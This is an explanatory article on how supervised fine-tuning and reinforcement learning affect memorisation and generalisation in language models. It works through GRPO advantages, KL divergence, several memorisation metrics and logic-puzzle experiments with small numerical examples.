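# Memorisation and generalisation in fine-tuned language models: definitions, measurement and the role of the training signal

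## Fine-tuning by examples and fine-tuning by reward

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a narrower task or kind of data. A fine-tuned model usually does well on the problems in its training set, and memorisation and generalisation are two explanations of that success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses this problem as an illustration: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so how many does he have now? After fine-tuning on this problem and thousands like it, a model answers 11, whether it has learned the method or has only learned to produce 11 after this wording. If the problem is changed so that Roger has 7 balls and buys 4 cans, a model that has learned the method answers 19, but one that has only learned to produce 11 may well answer 11 again.

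Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply written answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. According to Lambert, Chu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SFT memorises and RL generalises. Researchers have argued over that conclusion since, and the dispute centres on how each method changes a model's probabilities.

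### Base models and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six fully open models, describes pre-training four of them on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. A pre-trained model does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, a model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

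Below, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under discussion. In some experiments it has only been pre-trained, while in others its developer has already fine-tuned it, which matters when asking what the new training added. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights (the numbers inside it), normally in much smaller steps than pre-training. For the open model OLMo 2, the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, peaked at 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT.

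At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a prompt x and an answer y made of n tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Suppose the answer to Roger's problem is "It is 11". If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5, then "is" 0.8, then "11" 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04.

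### Training on written answers

An SFT training set is a collection of pairs, each with a prompt x and a target answer y. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average over these pairs of minus the log probability of the target answer:

L = −E log π(y | x), for pairs (x, y) from the training set,

where E means "the average of". With natural logarithms, a target with probability 0.04 contributes 3.22 to the average. If training raises the probability of "11" from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the other two tokens alone, the answer's probability becomes 0.36 and its contribution falls to 1.02. Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, each token of the target has its own term, and the model gets a correction at every position. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in pre-training, except that developers normally leave out the tokens of the prompt, so that the model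 learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the target. One change to the weights might improve the model's arithmetic, and another might link tennis balls and the name Roger to the number 11. If each change raises the probability of "11" to 0.9, they lower the loss on this example equally.

### Training on rewards

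RL requires problems and some way to check the answers, but no written solutions. The model produces a rollout, one complete answer sampled from its own distribution. A verifier, here a program that compares the final number with 11, then issues a reward r of 1 or 0. (For qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness, developers often train a separate reward model to give the score.) The quantity to increase is the expected reward of the model's own answers:

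J = E r(x, y), with x from the training problems and y sampled from π(· | x).

If the model reaches 11 in half of its attempts, J for this problem is 0.5. The training data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current model, so they change as the model changes. An SFT data set normally stays fixed throughout training.

Expected reward is a goal, and it takes an algorithm to turn rewards into changes of weights. The common choice for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage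 of rollout i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Four rollouts on Roger's problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Working in the rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 × 3 | 11 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 |
| 5 + 2 + 3 | 10 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 |
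| (5 + 2) × 3 | 21 | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 |
| 5 + 3 + 3 | 11 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 |

The update makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable and the tokens of the two wrong ones less probable. Both routes to 11 become more probable because the reward depends only on the final number. In this basic form, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a faulty step also becomes more probable if the final answer is right. GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. It tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved from 1 by more than a set margin in the intended direction, say 20 per cent, the token stops contributing to the update.

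A rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. When all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant in its formula for pass-or-fail rewards to stabilise the standard deviation.) Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step, and the four advantages in the table become +0.5 and −0.5. Groups tend to be larger than four in practice, and Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers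 per question.

Shao and colleagues also write SFT and GRPO as versions of one formula. In both, each update follows the direction that raises an answer's log probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the answer comes from the data set and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the model generates the answer, and the coefficient, which derives mainly from the advantage, can be negative.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

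Developers often do not want RL to carry the model too far from where it began, since a model in pursuit of reward can drift into repetitive or nonsensical text. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

J = E r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one RL started from, and β sets the penalty's strength. Shao and colleagues used a β of 0.04. Many later training runs for reasoning set β to zero, according to Lambert, but researchers still measure the KL divergence from π_ref to see how much fine-tuning has changed a model.

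KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y) ÷ Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. One can read it as an average of the log ratio over outcomes drawn from P, and for this reason the order of P and Q matters.

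Suppose a model solves Roger's problem in only two ways, by multiplying (5 + 2 × 3) or by repeated addition (5 + 3 + 3). Before fine-tuning it uses each half the time. Afterwards it multiplies in 90 per cent of its answers and adds in 10 per cent. With the fine-tuned model in first place,

KL(after ‖ before) = 0.9 log (0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 log (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

With the order reversed,

KL(before ‖ after) = 0.5 log (0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 log (0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51.

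The gap widens as the fine-tuned model uses repeated addition less often. At 1 per cent, KL(after ‖ before) is about 0.64 and KL(before ‖ after) is about 1.61. If the fine-tuned model stops using repeated addition altogether, KL(after ‖ before) rises only to 0.69, while KL(before ‖ after) becomes infinite. This is because KL(before ‖ after) averages over the old model's answers, which include some that the new model would never produce, whereas KL(after ‖ before) averages only over answers that the new model does produce.

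The KL penalty in RL takes the model being trained as its first distribution, which is called reverse KL. Forward KL takes the reference or target distribution first. A real language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the first distribution and averaging the difference in log probability between the two.

### Tests, checkpoints and chains of thought

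The SFT loss and the average reward on training problems don't measure how the model would perform on different problems, so measuring that requires a separate test. What the test can show depends on how its problems relate to the training data. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new problems of the same kind, under the same rules. For a model fine-tuned on short word problems, it could include a new one about apples in a cafeteria. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test differs from the training data in a stated way. The prompt might ask for the answer in base 8, in which Roger's eleven balls would be written as 13. The problems might need ten steps of arithmetic when the training problems needed two, or they might be about chemistry.

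The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks is partly a matter of choice. Shao and colleagues ran RL on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and counted every other benchmark, including Chinese school mathematics, as out-of-domain. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on one collection of mathematical problems, treated five other mathematics benchmarks as in-distribution, and reserved the OOD label for twelve tasks in areas such as science, planning and multilingual reasoning. The same new set of mathematics questions could therefore count as OOD in one study and in-distribution in another, so an OOD score means little without knowing how the test tasks differed from the training data.

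The timing of the test also matters. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training; K2 Team released 380 of them for their six models. Researchers can run the same tests on a series of checkpoints to see whether OOD accuracy rises along with ID accuracy or rises for a while and then falls, which a single test at the end would miss. Any comparison of SFT with RL is in practice between particular checkpoints, so the result can depend on where each training run is stopped.

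Most of the models in this literature write a chain of thought (CoT), a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. For Roger's problem, the chain might be "2 cans of 3 are 6 balls, and 5 plus 6 is 11". If an SFT target contains a chain of thought, the loss covers every token of it, so the model gets an example of the method as well as the result. If the target is only "11", the data doesn't show the method. In fine-tuning by reward, a verifier that checks only the final number doesn't constrain the steps, so the model can learn any chain of thought that tends to earn the reward.

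### How developers combine the two

Most current reasoning models with published recipes are trained with both SFT and RL, often with SFT first, although experiments often compare the two as alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, finds this order in the published recipes of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with SFT on long worked reasoning, followed by large-scale RL. Its developers then selected good outputs from the resulting model, ran SFT on those, and finished with more RL. For the newer DeepSeek-V4 model, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes training a separate expert model for each domain with SFT and then GRPO, before training a single model to match the experts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, also begins with SFT, which it says "sets the floor RL builds on".

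Developers usually apply SFT before RL, but not always. For their largest model, K2 Team trained five experts by RL directly after the pre-training stages, merged their weights, and used SFT last to repair remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats for tool use. However, the training data from before the RL stage included examples of reasoning and instruction following. The companies behind the leading closed models have not published their training methods in full.

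A finished product is therefore a poor guide to what either method does alone. To compare the methods, researchers apply each one separately to the same base model and keep other conditions as similar as they can. Hou and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics questions with SFT and with RL. The conditions still differed, because RL sampled eight rollouts per question, while the first SFT data sets contained at most one correct answer to each.

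## What counts as memorisation and what counts as generalisation

The outcome of such a comparison also depends on how the researchers define memorisation, because the same model can count as memorising under one definition but not under another. For example, a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand multiplications, including "17 × 24 = 408", and the model then answers 408 when a user asks for 17 × 24. As with Roger's tennis balls, the right answer alone doesn't show whether the model has learned the method or stored the line. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) add a third possibility in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation in language models: the model made the answer up and happened to be right. They see no clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation, and describe memorisation only roughly, as learning that involves little generalisation. Other researchers have tried to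 replace that description with a test.

### Completing a training text word for word

The most common test is extraction. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token prefix p in the training data and the model produces s when prompted with p. The model must use greedy decoding, which means it always writes its most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

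The 408 in the multiplication line is extractable whenever the model gets the answer right, even if it does so by multiplying. Researchers usually work with longer strings, which a model is less likely to produce by luck. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) cites one study that used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens with 50-token continuations, and another that used 32 tokens for both. But length doesn't help to separate recall from calculation when a rule determines the answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number that a model could in principle either calculate or recall.

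A failed extraction is also inconclusive, because the result can depend on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, with the same weights, produced 25 correct digits of pi after the prompt "3.14159" and 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

### Training with and without the item

Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that an item's presence in the training set makes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training item x as

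mem(x) = (average of M(f, x) over models f trained with x) − (average of M(f, x) over models f trained without x),

where M(f, x) is a score for the performance of model f on x. If models trained with the line "17 × 24 = 408" answer correctly 98 per cent of the time, and models trained without it 95 per cent of the time, the score is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. The line made almost no difference. Had the second figure been 10 per cent, the score would have been 0.88.

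The method needs many models. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. Unusual texts scored highest. A news item written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, while templated reports on stock options scored about 0.04, because a model trained without one such report was still trained on many others like it.

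A low score does not by itself show that a model has generalised. If the training set also contains "24 × 17 = 408", or if the product appeared in the base model's pre-training data, removing one line changes little, and the score is close to zero even for a model that cannot multiply.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter version. When a model trains without an item, its loss on that item first falls, as the model learns the general pattern, and later rises, as the model starts to memorise other items. Their "contextual memorisation" begins only when the loss of the model trained with the item drops below the lowest point of that curve:

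score = (lowest loss without x − loss with x) ÷ (lowest loss without x).

Suppose the probability of 408 is 0.98 with the line in the training set and never exceeds 0.95 without it. The losses are 0.020 and 0.051, so the score, which is the proportional reduction in loss, is about 0.61. The counterfactual score for nearly the same situation was 0.03, because that score is a difference in accuracy. Numbers from different measures are therefore not comparable, and even the order in which a model memorises things can depend on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language and followed three of them. Judged by a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The order was reversed under the counterfactual and contextual criteria.

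### Correcting for predictability

Retraining is too expensive for large models, so some researchers compare training texts with similar texts that the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn this into a statistical test. They take N unseen control texts, compute the probability that the model assigns to each, and calculate

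p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the training text) ÷ (N + 1).

For the multiplication line, suitable controls would be products the developer left out of the training set, such as 17 × 23 and 18 × 24. If 40 of 99 controls score at least as high as the answer 408 does, p is 0.41 and the result does not support a claim of memorisation. If none does, p is 0.01. The test limits only false claims of memorisation, so a text that fails it may still be in the weights.

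Correcting for predictability matters most for short texts, including answers like 408, which are far shorter than ten tokens. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries that postdate that data. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the newer ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the single match among the newer passages was text that the model had probably seen elsewhere.

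Some researchers doubt that extraction is evidence of memorisation at all. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), repeating an earlier experiment, took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised and removed every exact occurrence of them from the pre-training data. A model trained on the remaining data could still complete a significant fraction of the sequences. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of such sequences remain in the data, and that researchers should account for predictable text by comparing it with controls. This reply seems sound for prose, but suitable controls are hard to choose because they have to be truly unseen and just as predictable.

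Cooper and colleagues also separate what a model has memorised from what a user could extract. They estimate, using a newer book by the same author for comparison, that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3 per cent would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They would reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that the model has memorised and a user could extract.

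A cheaper correction needs no control texts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, count a continuation s of a training prefix p as memorised if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n,

where m and n are thresholds, and P(s) is the average probability of s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The second condition removes common phrases. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because the name is a usual placeholder. Between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the older criterion would have labelled as memorised, in the largest OPT and Llama models of the study, failed the new one.

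This correction works less well for arithmetic. The probability of 408 might be 0.98 after "17 × 24 =" and 0.001 after a random prompt, which gives a ratio of 980. A model that multiplies perfectly has the same high ratio, because the right answer depends on the question. The measure filters out common text, but it doesn't filter out answers like 408 that can be computed from the prompt.

### Memorisation in bits

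Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as stored information. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode with that model's help, so a model that knows a text well makes it short. To set aside what any good model would know, they bring in a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. What they call unintended memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

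U(x) = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p(x)).

If the reference model gives 408 a probability of 0.001 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.98, the fine-tuned model saves 9.94 bits. With a better reference model that gives it 0.95, the saving is 0.04 bits. With a reference model that multiplies perfectly, the answer takes no bits and the saving is zero, even if the fine-tuned model has only stored the line.

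The measure works best where there is no rule to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, so that everything a model retained was memorisation, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 with a similar method and a different family of models, so the figure is not universal. If the lower figure held for a model with 7 billion parameters, its capacity would be about 680 megabytes, while a few thousand worked answers take up a few megabytes. Pre-training has already used some of that capacity, but lack of room is unlikely to force a fine-tuned model of this size to learn the rule instead of memorising the answers.

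On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, report the opposite order for small models trained from scratch on an artificial grammar. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly would encode each string in 20.93 bits, and it could use fewer only by learning particular strings. Early in training, the models approached that value on both training strings and unseen strings. Later, the larger models went below it on training strings and got worse on unseen ones.

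### Solving the original and failing a variant

Under the behavioural definition, a model has memorised a problem if it solves the problem as it appeared in training but fails a close variant. Applying this definition requires access to neither the weights nor the training data. The changed version of Roger's problem was a test of this kind. Similarly, if a model was trained on 17 × 24 = 408, one can ask it for 17 × 25, which is 425.

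Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, who study models that write computer code, express the idea as a "memorisation advantage":

|p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|,

where y is the correct output for a training input x, and x′ is a similar input that the model hasn't seen. In practice they alter a prompt in small steps that a human reader would ignore, and record the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. The correct output stays the same throughout, as it would if one changed "17 × 24" to "17 times 24". Changing 24 to 25 is a harder test, since the old answer becomes wrong. The LiMem score applies this kind of test to whole sets of problems by combining accuracy on the originals with consistency under alteration.

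Djiré and colleagues caution that a large drop can come from a gap in knowledge as well as from memorisation. Testing one variant is also not enough, because a model that multiplies correctly 95 per cent of the time will still miss one product in twenty, and a model that has stored 17 × 24 = 408 could get 17 × 25 = 425 by adding 17. A convincing test needs many products, most of them far from any training item.

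The table shows what each measure would give for two imaginary models that both answer 408. One has learned to multiply, and the other has stored the line and can't multiply.

| Measure | Model that multiplies | Model that stored the line |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction from "17 × 24 =" | 408 | 408 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 | 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97 |
| Probability of the answer, compared with unseen products | About the same | Much higher |
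| P(s given p) ÷ P(s) | 980 | 980 |
| Bits saved, weak reference model | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Bits saved, reference that multiplies perfectly | 0 | 0 |
| Answer to 17 × 25 | 425 | 408 or another wrong number |

Three of the measures distinguish between the models: the counterfactual score, the comparison with unseen products and the altered problem. Each includes a case that the model must handle without the stored line.

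### New variants, other tasks and earlier abilities

Researchers also use "generalisation" inconsistently. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents about invented events and then asked questions about them. They call a correct answer "factual memorisation", but other researchers would call it generalisation, because the model has to use what it learned in a form it never saw.

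In work on fine-tuning, "generalisation" refers to at least three results. A model fine-tuned on multiplication might solve new multiplication problems, such as 83 × 46. It might improve on other tasks, such as calculations in chemistry, which is called transfer. Or it might still translate French as well as the base model did, which is called retention, or not forgetting.

None of these implies another. A model may learn a multiplication method that works for every pair of numbers and still not improve at chemistry, because it lacks knowledge of chemistry. It may also improve at chemistry without getting better at multiplication, for instance because fine-tuning taught it to write out its steps or to put the answer in the place the grading program checks. A model whose weights never changed retains all its earlier abilities but has learned nothing, and a model that has mastered multiplication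 may have lost its ability to use French during fine-tuning.

A single score after fine-tuning can mix transfer with retention. If a model solves 60 of 100 chemistry problems both before and after fine-tuning, it may be solving the same 60, or it may have gained ten and lost ten others. A score of 40 after fine-tuning could mean that the model never had the skill or that fine-tuning damaged it. Distinguishing the two requires the base model's score on the same test.

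### Two meanings in one paper

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation in a footnote as a model's capacity to generate "near-exact copies of training examples" when prompted. This is the extraction definition with some allowance for small differences. The experiments, however, test how well a model performs under rules that differ from those it was trained on. In a card game, the model trains with jack, queen and king all counting as 10, and the test prompt says that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model trains with compass directions, and the test prompt allows only directions such as left and right. The metrics are success rate and per-step accuracy, neither of which counts copies of training answers.

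A model can fail a changed prompt without having memorised the answer it gives. In the multiplication example, suppose the test prompt says that × now means addition, so the answer to 17 × 24 is 41. A model that answers 408 may have memorised that line from its training data, or it may be multiplying correctly and ignoring the new instruction. If it also answers 3,818 to 83 × 46, which was not in its training data, it can't have copied that answer. It has learned a general rule and applied it instead of the one in the prompt.

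Under the footnote's definition, "SFT memorises" would mean that supervised training leaves a model able to reproduce more of its training examples than RL does. Testing this would require giving each kind of model prompts from the training set and matched prompts from outside it, then counting the copies. Chu and colleagues report no such count, so the claim in this sense is untested. In one failure they print, the model seems to apply an old rule rather than copy an example. The instruction is "Turn right to face northwest", and the permitted turns are left, right, slightly left and slightly right, but the model outputs a turn to the northwest. It could have read that direction off the prompt. It could also have recalled it, because the routes for this test came from the same database of 1,000 New York routes as the training data.

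The results directly support the claim under the behavioural definition, since further SFT lowered accuracy under the new rule in every version of the two tasks and RL raised it. But "memorises" then means that SFT makes a model keep to the rule it was trained on, and such a model could still play unfamiliar hands well by that rule. A changed rule is also a more distant variant than 17 × 25, because the model has to notice and follow an instruction as well as calculate. Part of the result is the loss of an ability the model already had. On the text version of the navigation task, the checkpoint from which both methods started chose the right step under the new rule 80.8 per cent of the time, and further SFT reduced this to 1.3 per cent.

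### Word-for-word memorisation during supervised fine-tuning

Other researchers have applied the extraction test to supervised fine-tuning, though most have not compared it with RL. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 examples per data set, for up to eight epochs. After each epoch they prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and checked whether it produced the next 20 exactly. The table gives the percentage of training examples for which it did so, without any steps to prevent memorisation.

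| Model | Question answering | Summarisation | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 9.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 12.8 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 17.7 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20.8 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 25.7 |

Larger models memorised more, and memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the models reached their best task scores or their best predictions of held-out text. So a model can store training examples word for word while still getting better at new ones, and copying does not show that generalisation has stopped. The usual practice of stopping training when held-out performance peaks therefore comes too late to prevent copying. Slack and Al Moubayed tried stopping earlier, once short phrases matching the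 training data became frequent in the model's output. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced memorisation from 18.0 to 8.1 per cent, but task performance ended 8.7 points below its best. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked the Pythia models and found that much of the memorisation in pre-training also happens early.

Some of the matches that Slack and Al Moubayed found could be predictable text, because 20 tokens of a news story may include stock phrases and they had no matched unseen texts for comparison. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoided that problem by using invented documents. Models completed almost none of the final 50 tokens of these documents before training, and almost none of the held-out documents at any point, so exact completions of the training documents have to come from memory. When 5 per cent of the data was invented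 documents and 95 per cent was ordinary web text, the models learned facts that they could use to answer questions. When invented documents made up half or all of the data, the models appeared to go straight to word-for-word memorisation, with no observable period of generalisation. Varied documents improved question answering more than bare lists of the invented facts, which improved it least.

The amount of copying also depends on which weights change and what the targets are. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found little to extract after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned this way on medical conversations, fewer than five of the generated samples came close to the training text. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) changed the target instead.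 In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training rewards only the token that comes next in the text. In a test that continued the pre-training of a Pythia model, the teacher and a model trained the ordinary way had memorised 2,117 examples in common, and the distilled student memorised 361 of them. The student and the ordinarily trained model were trained on the same text, so changing the target alone can remove most of the copying.

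Exact matching may miss much of what models retain. A worked solution with a few words changed fails a string comparison, even if every step comes from the training set. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) compared outputs with fine-tuning data by meaning and found at least ten times as much recoverable data as approximate string matching would have shown. The recovered material included data from RL as well as SFT.

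## Measuring memorisation by altering training problems

Researchers can test a model on altered versions of its training problems to catch memorisation that a search for copied text would miss. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) based a score on such tests and applied it to logic puzzles that a program can generate, solve and alter. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't compare it with reinforcement learning. A later version, published in December 2025, uses two generated benchmarks instead of one.

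### Knights and Knaves

In these puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. In one, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's claim would amount to "Jacob is a knave", which neither a knight nor a knave could say. So Oliver is a knight, his claim is true, and Jacob is a knave.

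In general, let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution is a choice of roles that makes this formula true:

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N).

The generator draws a random statement for each of N people, combining simple claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A solver then tries all 2ᴺ combinations of roles and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one is consistent with the statements. Another program writes a chain of thought, which assumes a role for one person at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. With the settings Xie and colleagues chose, there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, and a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

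The programs can also alter a puzzle in six ways.

| Alteration | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New statement | One person says something different | Changes |
| New leaf | One simple claim inside a statement changes | Changes |
| Uncommon names | Oliver becomes, say, Zephyr | Same roles |
| New role names | Knight and knave become, say, saint and sinner | Same roles |
| New order | The statements appear in a different order | Same |
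| Swapped roles | Knaves tell the truth and knights lie | The two words change places |

For example, if Oliver's claim becomes "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight", only one leaf has changed, but both men are now knights.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini separately on each puzzle size from two to eight people. Each training set had 1,000 puzzles, except the two-person set, which had only 200 because so few two-person puzzles exist. Some runs used the answers alone as targets, and others used generated reasoning steps followed by the answer. They trained Llama3-8B for 50 epochs, but GPT-4o-mini for only five because of the cost.

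The puzzles were hard for the models of 2024. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no model among the 17 leading ones tested without fine-tuning solved more than 70 per cent of the two-person puzzles or more than 11 per cent of the eight-person ones. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later reported that o3-mini at its high setting solved 83 per cent of eight-person puzzles.

### The memorisation score

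The score is called LiMem, for "local inconsistency-based memorisation". It combines a model's accuracy on a set of puzzles with its consistency ratio, the share of the solved puzzles that it still solves after an alteration:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 training puzzles, and still solves 500 of those 900 after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency ratio is 500 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.56, so its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.4. This is the share of all the puzzles that the model solves only in their original form, (900 − 500) ÷ 1,000. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the accuracy is needed to interpret it.

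A model can also get a fairly high score without having memorised anything. Suppose a model solves any puzzle half the time, at random, whether or not the puzzle was in its training set. It would solve about 500 of 1,000 puzzles and then about 250 of those 500 after alteration, for a score of 0.25. Xie and colleagues therefore also scored their models on unseen puzzles. A model can't have memorised those, so any inconsistency on them must have another cause, and only the amount by which the score on training puzzles exceeds the score on unseen ones is evidence of memorisation.

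Even this comparison needs care, because the score can't exceed the accuracy, which is usually lower on unseen puzzles. If the model that scored 0.4 solves 50 of 100 unseen puzzles and 28 of those after alteration, its score drops to 0.22, although its consistency ratio is still 0.56. The consistency ratios are easier to compare. For example, a model might solve 50 unseen puzzles and 900 training puzzles. If it still solves 40 of the unseen ones after alteration but only 500 of the training ones, it has probably memorised some of the training puzzles.

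### Results of fine-tuning on the puzzles

GPT-4o-mini solved nearly every training puzzle at several sizes, and Llama3-8B did well on the smaller puzzles. The memorisation score reached about 50 per cent on eight-person training puzzles and was lower on easier ones. GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama3-8B. For five- and eight-person puzzles, the consistency ratio was higher on unseen puzzles than on training puzzles, as one would expect if the models had memorised some of the harder training puzzles. For three-person puzzles, the two ratios were similar, so the evidence of memorisation is weak.

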